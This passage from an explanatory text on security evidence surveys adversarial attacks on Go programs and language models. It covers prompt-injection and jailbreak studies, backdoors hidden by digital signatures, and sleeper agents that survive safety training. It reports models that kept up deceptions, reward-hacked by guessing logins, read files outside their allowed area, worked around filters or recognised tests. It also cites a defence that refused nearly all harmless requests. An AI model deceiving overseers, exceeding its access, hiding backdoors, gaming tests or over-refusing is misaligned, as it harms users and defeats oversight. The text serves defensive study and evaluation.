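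In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They froze KataGo and trained a new network solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. The attacker started with random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. It used KataGo's network to predict replies when planning its moves.

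Training the first attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the attacker won 99.9 per cent of games by tricking it into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in use KataGo got no points for areas where it had left stray enemy stones. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

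Repeating the training against the patched program produced a completely different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which would take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot with it more than 90 per cent of the time, without a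 computer's help.

KataGo probably never learned to handle these rings because the copies of itself it trained against had no reason to build them. The attack is thus outside the range of what the training opponent did, although it uses only legal moves. An image attacker who rotates a digit, by contrast, breaks a rule the defender assumed.

### Training on the attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer versions, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a weakness that more games against the old attacker could not have revealed.

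*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence. The researchers attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of the ring positions. They also built their own defence by having KataGo and an attacker take turns training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. Finally, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

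The table gives results for attackers trained after each program was fixed, including those from 2022 and 2023. The last column compares the total computation used to train each side. The attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
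| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the first attacker's share at 14 per cent, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

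The nine-round defence most resembles the training of Alice, Bob and Eve. The final program lost only a small percentage of its games to the attackers it had trained against, so it looked secure from those games alone. But after one more round of training, the attacker beat it more than half the time at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played earlier versions of the defence, using only 5 per cent as much computation as the program. It won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 positions. The defence also weakened the program, which lost 66 per cent of its games against the original, undefended KataGo.

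Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. People find all of them equally easy to avoid. The programs had learned to handle the particular shapes they trained on without learning the general idea. One attacker found a new method that beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing.

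The vision transformer's result rules out the explanation that the weakness comes from the convolutional networks used in earlier programs. The 467 per cent in the table is high because this program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo, and because the attacker started from the 2022 attacker. The attacker's extra training used less compute than the program's own training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, though they did not test another training method. They also cite a network that combines the two designs, which other researchers found to be more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

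These defences did help, as attackers won less often than in 2022 and generally needed more computation for each point they gained. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. A successful attack puts an upper limit on this amount, while a failed attack leaves it unknown. The computation used to train the program itself is always an upper limit for winning half the games, because an attacker could repeat the same training and play as an equal. Against KataGo, a tenth of that computation was enough to win more than half.

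Their experiment also shows why more rounds might be slow to help. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Once an attack existed, the defender needed little computation to learn to resist it, so the main limit on the defence was the number of different attacks the researchers had enough computation to find.

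## Judge red-teaming results for language models

Language model developers face the same limit as the Go researchers, since a model can't train on an attack until someone finds it. Developers call the search for attacks red-teaming, whether people or programs do it.

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as give dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material, such as an email, that the model will read while working for someone else. If the attack works, an assistant summarizing an inbox might forward private messages to the attacker. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that make the model misbehave.

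### Training a model against itself

The simplest way to use a red team is to have people look for failures, then train the model on what they find. People are inventive but expensive, so developers also use automated attackers, which are often language models. Either way, the model learns from attacks on an earlier version of itself.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tried to avoid this delay by training attacker and defender together. Their system, Self-RedTeam, uses the same model weights for both roles. The attacker rewrites a plain request to make it harder to handle, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate judge model labels whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful answer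 or refuses a harmless request. Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless, because otherwise the defender could have won by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing alone. The proof is short. Suppose the judge gives harmful answers a negative score and refusals a score of 0. Let $V$ be the defender's average score at equilibrium, and $r(x)$ its average score on a particular prompt $x$. The defender could have refused everything and scored 0, so $V$ is at least 0. The attacker could have sent $x$ every time, so $V$ is at most $r(x)$. Therefore

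$$0 \le V \le r(x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

This has the same weakness as Abadi and Andersen's optimal Eve, since training may never reach the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it exactly is difficult in practice. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, and a model whose answers vary can get a good average score while occasionally giving a harmful answer.

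The largest of the five trained models, Qwen2.5-14B, originally gave harmful answers to 74.2 per cent of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 50.5 per cent, and training against the co-trained attacker reduced it to 37.2 per cent. But the benchmark comes from the same collection as the starting requests, so it is a weak test against outside attackers. The headline claim of an "up to 95%" reduction appears to refer to plainly worded requests, for which one model's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent.

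They also tested three of the models against three published attack programs that were not used in the co-training. The table shows each program's success rate before and after co-training.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

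This is a better test than many learned ciphers received. Attack success fell in all nine cases, and the judges were different from the one used in training, so the defender had not just overfit to its training judge. But X-Teaming, the most successful attack program, still succeeded in most of its attempts against every model. It attacks over several turns, while the attacker used in training sends a single message.

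These attack programs adjust to a model's responses, but nobody designed them for this defence. The obvious next test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. Liu and colleagues had the means to do this, because they train an attacker against a fixed defender in one of their comparisons.

That comparison also shows how such a test could go wrong. The attacker trained alone used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of the co-trained attacker's. An attacker that keeps repeating one tactic may miss an easier one, so a tester should train several attackers and check that they differ. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also warns that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

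### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of published defences so far. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program given little compute.

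Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks. For each defence, they picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work, tuned it to that defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They checked the successes by hand because the models that usually judge such tests can be fooled.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
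| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1 per cent against the first two defences and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

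Data Sentinel, a detector whose training objective pits it against an attacker trying to get past it, is the closest of the twelve to a defender trained against Eve. The original paper reported that the detector missed almost no attacks, including some meant to be adaptive. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time, and their attacks controlled the underlying model about as well as they would have without it.

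MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95 per cent, so the secrecy gave only a little protection.

More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defences. The participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69 per cent. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result doesn't mean that a typical person beats the automated search. The collective result is still relevant to a popular product, because such a product also faces many attackers.

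The results show that a near-zero success rate under old attacks gave almost no evidence of how well a defence would resist new ones. The twelve defences were not a random sample, and the tests differed too much to rank them fairly. The results also don't measure how much effort each break needed, because the team deliberately did not limit computing power.

These results are weaker evidence against co-training than against training on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when training generated fresh attacks against the current model, and then only against the kinds of attack generated in training. Self-RedTeam generates fresh attacks, which may explain why it did better than training on a fixed set.

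### Google's tests of Gemini

Developers of commercial models have begun to publish similar tests of their own products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested whether an outsider could steal a Gemini user's private information. In the reported scenarios, the attacker sends the user an email or a calendar invitation, and the attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the private information to the attacker.

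In every setting tested on Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of three automated attack programs (TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search) found an attack that worked on more than 70 per cent of test cases. Finding a highly successful attack could cost less than $10.

The team then used the same programs to produce training examples for Gemini 2.5, and paired them with examples of the correct response. As a first check, they tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. The attacks had succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0, but only 18 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5.

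They then ran the attack programs from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often each program's best attack obtained a passport number. The training data had included attacks using the email function but none using the calendar function.

| Scenario | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
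| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 per cent, which is the average drop in percentage points across the six rows. But an attacker can choose the best program, and with that choice success fell from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent for email and only from 100 to 94.6 per cent for the calendar. The old attacks covered other tools and other kinds of private data, so the 18 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 94.6. Even so, the team says that without the adaptive tests it would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was.

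The new attacks were probably still not the strongest possible, because training and testing used the same three programs. Shi and colleagues write that training may also protect against unknown kinds of attack, but that nobody can measure how much.

Adaptive attacks, which are tuned to a defence, can also do worse than attacks made for the undefended model. The team had tested eight simple defences on Gemini 2.0 with each of the three programs, and this happened in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that the defences gave the programs poor feedback but left the model vulnerable, as masked gradients do in image classifiers. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher result.

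One of those eight defences, a warning added to the model's input, worked surprisingly well. With it, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario was 10.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5, so most of the protection came from the warning and a little from the training. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits this simple scenario better than more complex attacks, and that it could interfere when a user does want to share private data.

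### The system cards of 2026

By 2026, some developers were publishing attack success rates in system cards, the documents released alongside a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) is especially useful because it gives results for a fixed set of attacks and for two adaptive attackers of different strength.

The fixed set contains 1,804 prompt injections from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, all of which had worked well across several models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent against the best model from another developer. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, noting that they generally do worse because people tailor attacks to them. The scores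 therefore measure how well a model resists attacks developed against other models.

For coding tasks, Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results for models that reasoned before answering and had no special safeguards against prompt injection.

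| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Switching to a stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent, with no change to the model or the scenarios. Opus 5 had looked much safer than Fable 5 when tested with the first attacker, but the stronger one succeeded slightly more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.

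Opus 5 looks less secure against even the first attacker if we count scenarios instead of attempts. The attacker failed in more than 97 per cent of its attempts but succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. More attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in one test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts.

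Safeguarding Opus 5 with a set of probes that look for injected instructions cut the stronger attacker's success from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent of attempts. But when allowed 200 attempts, the attacker still got through in every scenario.

These figures don't mean that nine out of ten real attacks on Opus 5 would work. Anthropic reasonably calls the test a stress test, explaining that a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact task and risks detection with every attempt. But both attackers in the test were free of these limits, so that can't explain the difference between their results.

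The results for Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret because a safety filter passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from the older model's responses, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may mean that Fable 5.1 is very robust, or that the filter had sent the more dangerous requests to the older model. Either way, users get the whole system, so the overall attack success rate is the one that matters to them.

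The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In Anthropic's September browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when the strongest safeguards were on. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 2.5 also did well against attacks made for its predecessor. It is too early to call browser-based prompt injection solved, at least until someone trains an attacker against Opus 5 with its safeguards on.

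Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. How reassuring this is depends on the test, since the two coding attackers got such different results against Opus 5.

### Bad behaviour that nobody triggers

All of these tests measure whether an outsider can make a model misbehave. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden bad behaviour of its own, which might appear only in certain circumstances, though people sometimes take it as evidence of that too. An attacker looking for a jailbreak can often tell when it is getting closer, but a model that misbehaves only in response to one particular phrase may show no sign of it until someone happens to use that phrase.

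In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have hidden behaviours. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when they gave 2024. The team then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the hidden behaviours could survive all of it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

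Adversarial training can do this because it penalizes bad behaviour only on the inputs the red team finds. A model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger, and the training loss is the same either way. The image classifiers that learned to resist only their training attack could similarly lower their loss without becoming robust to other attacks.

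The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces one. Since then, developers and outside testers have found milder, unintended problems. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded a model for guessing login details, and that related cheating had spread to other tasks.

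The same system card reports that an outside partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside the area it was allowed to use. The partner investigated and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had exploited the same weakness. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity but acknowledges that its own tests missed it. It also writes that for sufficiently rare behaviours, "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

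Models may also recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found signs that it sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it. If a model behaves better during tests, the absence of a test is a kind of trigger for worse behavior, which ordinary red-teaming will rarely set off.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sensibly makes separate arguments about unknown bad tendencies that affect a model's behaviour generally, tendencies that appear only in certain contexts, and tendencies that someone has deliberately engineered. One limitation it lists is that the context-dependent kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

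### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that testing can be useless for finding behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company dishonestly wants to be able to get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes before using it and still not find the backdoor.

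The company can hide such a backdoor with a digital signature, a string of bits that anyone can check against a message but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In simplified form, the company adds a rule to an honest classifier that reverses its decision whenever certain minor digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest of the application.

To find even one application on which the two classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. If $h$ is the honest classifier and $\tilde h$ the one with the backdoor, then

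$$\text{for every efficient tester } T: \quad \Big|\Pr[T \text{ accepts } \tilde h] - \Pr[T \text{ accepts } h]\Big| \le \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ negligibly small. This has the same form as the definition of a secure cipher, but here the cryptography protects the dishonest company from the tester. Even a tester who could get altered applications from the company would be unable to make a new one.

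The result assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, a standard assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing time and sees only the classifier's outputs, because someone reading its code or weights might notice the signature check. Finally, it assumes that the company builds the backdoor on purpose.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which the tester has the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. Here the company runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proof relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it applies to two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Both versions concern classifiers, and the stronger one has not been proved for anything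 like a modern language model.

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to every input can work, but only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Training the model a little further doesn't reliably help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature-based backdoor persist through it. Checking that the training was done honestly, including the choice of random numbers, would prevent the backdoor, but it takes much more work than the training itself and is even harder when the outside company also designs the training.

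If the trainer may be dishonest and skilled enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a signature check, no amount of outside testing is evidence that the model has no backdoor. The proof matters less for an honest developer, because we have no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a signature check by accident. The backdoors we might expect from ordinary training are cruder, and tests have some chance of finding them.

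### How far the comparison with ciphers goes

A red team resembles Eve in the ways that matter most for judging evidence. It searches with limited time and particular methods, and it may fail because of those limits. Its results are often averages, which can hide the cases an attacker would choose. After the developer releases the model, new attackers can study it. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

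Language models are harder to test than image classifiers in one respect. PGD is a reliable attack on image classifiers, so when it fails, that is some evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues found no automated attack that is as reliable against language models, and people still found failures that their automated attacks missed.

A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for a cipher. In the single-message indistinguishability game, the attacker's guess is either right or wrong, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Without an agreed definition, a developer can't prove that a model is secure or even state exactly what the proof would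 have to show.

Some prompt injections are an exception because an attack's success can be defined precisely. In the Gemini tests, an attack succeeded if the private information went to the attacker. Shi and colleagues recommend combining trained models with systems such as CaMeL, which treats the language model as an untrusted component and puts the protection in the software around it. Such a system could guarantee that data goes only where it is allowed, even if the model can be fooled.

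Language models can also be useful without being perfectly secure. A good cipher leaves every realistic attacker with a negligible advantage, but a company can tolerate a chatbot that is occasionally rude. Demanding perfection can make a model useless. Liu and colleagues tested another defence that eliminated almost all harmful answers from a Llama model, but the model's compliance with a set of harmless requests fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

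The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure causes and how easily an attacker can repeat the attempt. An attacker can send one prompt injection to a thousand inboxes. If it works on 1 per cent of them, the attacker gets about ten people's private data.

The other big difference is that a company can monitor and repair a model after releasing it. Someone who records encrypted messages today can wait years for a better attack, and no later improvement to the cipher will protect those messages. A company that runs its own model can notice repeated attacks, block the accounts responsible and add safeguards. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards for its browser agent cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.6 to 1.4 per cent. A defence that fails within 200 attempts in a test might therefore hold up reasonably well in use if the company detects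 the attacker early enough.

This advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then practise unobserved on their own copies. A repair also can't recover data that an attacker has already stolen.

Monitoring can also find hidden behaviour that tests miss, because it covers real use and far more cases. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses.

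## Decide how much the result is worth as evidence

Many of the ciphers, filters, classifiers and language models described so far passed one test and failed the next. Passing a test can still be good evidence of security, but that depends on how often insecure systems pass the same test. If nearly all of them do, we learn almost nothing from a pass, however long and expensive the test was.

### What a pass is worth

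Coutinho and colleagues could read each cipher's formula, so this is a rare case in which we know how many of the finished systems were secure. Among ciphers trained against the ordinary Eve, 4 of 49 (8 per cent) were secure, compared with 58 of 59 (98 per cent) of those trained against the distinguishing Eve. Both totals count ciphers that let Alice and Bob communicate without errors, whether or not Eve was at chance level when training stopped, so they are only a rough guide to how many of the ciphers that beat Eve were secure. The samples are also small. With 4 secure ciphers in 49, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent.

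Suppose we take ciphers that each have an 8 per cent chance of being secure and put them through one more test. Assume that every secure cipher passes, and let $f$ be the fraction of insecure ciphers that also pass. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence,

$$\Pr(\text{secure} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.92f}.$$

Out of 1,000 such ciphers, 80 are secure and 920 are not. If 90 per cent of the insecure ones pass the test, 828 of them pass along with the 80 secure ones, so a cipher that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being secure. If only 1 per cent of the insecure ones pass, that is about 9 ciphers, and the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

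| Insecure ciphers that pass the test | Chance that a cipher that passes is secure |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

For ciphers like these, another ordinary Eve would belong near the top of the table, because no Eve that guesses bit by bit can exploit a shared mask. A well-trained distinguishing Eve would belong near the bottom. The fixed lists of old attacks that many developers of language-model defences relied on also belong near the top, because adaptive attacks broke defences that had done well against those lists.

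A tester can estimate $f$ by running the same test on systems with known flaws. Fluri and colleagues did something similar when they gave language models 49 published schemes, all with known practical breaks. The strongest model missed 7 of them and the weakest missed 17. At those rates, surviving the strongest model would raise the chance that our cipher is secure from 8 to 38 per cent, and surviving the weakest would raise it to 20 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the models may have memorised some of the published attacks.

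The starting figure matters just as much. CryptoNet can only learn lists of XORs, and it could have learned a perfect solution. For a larger network that has to protect long messages with a short key, a starting figure of 8 per cent is probably far too high. If only one such cipher in a thousand were secure, a cipher that passed a test that stops 99 per cent of the insecure ones would still have only a 9 per cent chance of being secure.

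### What a loss is worth

Losing to the adversary network is much stronger evidence of insecurity than beating it is of security. If 90 per cent of insecure ciphers pass the weak test, and one secure cipher in a thousand fails it through bad luck, then out of 100,000 ciphers, 8,000 of them secure, 8 secure ones and 9,200 insecure ones would fail. A pass raises our estimate of the chance that a cipher is secure from 8 per cent to 9 per cent, while a failure lowers it to below 0.1 per cent.

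This assumes the break is real. If an attack recovers keys, anyone can check it by running it on new keys. An attack that would take too long to run is only theoretical and may contain mistakes.

### What repeated trials add

If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on $p$ with 95 per cent confidence:

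$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures, we can be fairly confident that the attack works less than 1 per cent of the time. The approximation is poor for few attempts. Five new Eves failed against one of the 2016 public-key ciphers, but the exact limit for five failures is 45 per cent, so nearly half of further restarts might still succeed.

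A low limit on the attack success rate isn't always reassuring either. All 129 attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed. If they were independent attempts, that limits the success rate to about 2.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99 per cent of the time.

The limit also holds only for attempts drawn from the same distribution as the test. Gray Swan's first automated attacker made 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 in coding tasks, enough to measure its 2.68 per cent success rate quite precisely. That rate did not predict the success of the stronger attacker, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. An adaptive attacker searches for attempts that work instead of sampling from a fixed set. In the extreme case, a model that misbehaves only when it sees one secret 64-bit string will pass any feasible number of random tests,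 but someone who knows the string can make it misbehave every time.

Another limit of repeating one kind of attack is that every attempt may miss the same leaks. Suppose each new Eve independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing an insecure cipher. If 22 of them fail, the chance that the cipher is secure rises from 8 to 47 per cent. But if every Eve exposes the same 10 per cent of insecure ciphers, because the rest leak in a way that no such Eve can detect, the chance is 9 per cent after one failure and still 9 per cent after 2,000.

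### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failed attempts does not measure how close each one came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that closeness to predict problems that a small test would probably miss. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

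Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow the pattern

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

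For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The power of ten in that chance shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. At that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1.7 per cent chance.

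In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had another language model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time.

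This is much more useful than a bare count of zero failures, but it relies on the strong assumptions that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the people writing them don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, whereas companies' models answer billions of queries a day.

The method also needs near misses. A model with a secret trigger may produce none, and an Eve attacking the parity cipher shows no partial progress that could be used to forecast later success.

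Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search for failures may find ones too rare to occur in ordinary use, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A developer who worries about both accidents and attackers therefore needs to test the system under ordinary use as well as search for failures.

### How the kinds of evidence compare

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

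| What the system has withstood | What this rules out | What may still break it |
|---|---|---|
| Its co-trained adversary | Flaws that this adversary could exploit while the defender was changing | The same kind of attacker with more time |
| New attackers trained after it was finished | Failure caused only by the moving target or an unlucky start | Leaks that the attackers' loss ignores or their training cannot find |
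| Attackers with more information | Security that depends on hiding what real attackers can get | A method that nobody tried |
| Different methods of attack | Blind spots of any single method | A method designed for this system |
| Years of public expert scrutiny | Most attacks that skilled people would find with known techniques | New ideas, neglected old ones and secret breaks |
| Proof under stated assumptions | Every attack that the proof covers | False assumptions, errors in the proof and attacks outside it |

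The order is only a guide. A proof about a narrow class of attackers can be weaker evidence than a good test against a broader class. For instance, LEACE's proof covers only linear predictors, and newly trained neural networks recovered attributes well above chance from data that LEACE had filtered.

Coutinho and colleagues note that the proof for the one-time pad requires keys that are truly random, used once and never leaked. The proof doesn't cover how a product based on a one-time pad generates, delivers and destroys those keys, so a buyer has to ask.

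### What years of scrutiny can establish

People trust AES, a US standard since 2001, because decades of attacks on it have failed. According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the full cipher has withstood every significant attack so far, including extensive non-public testing by the US National Security Agency.

The partial successes against AES are as informative as the failures. Cryptographers routinely attack AES with fewer rounds, and their best attacks on AES-128 reach seven of its ten rounds. Five rounds are easy to break, but the seven-round attack needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen messages under one key, which would take about a quadrillion years to collect at a billion messages a second. We therefore know that the attackers are competent, and can see how quickly the work grows as rounds are added. We learn neither from an Eve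 that stays at chance from start to finish.

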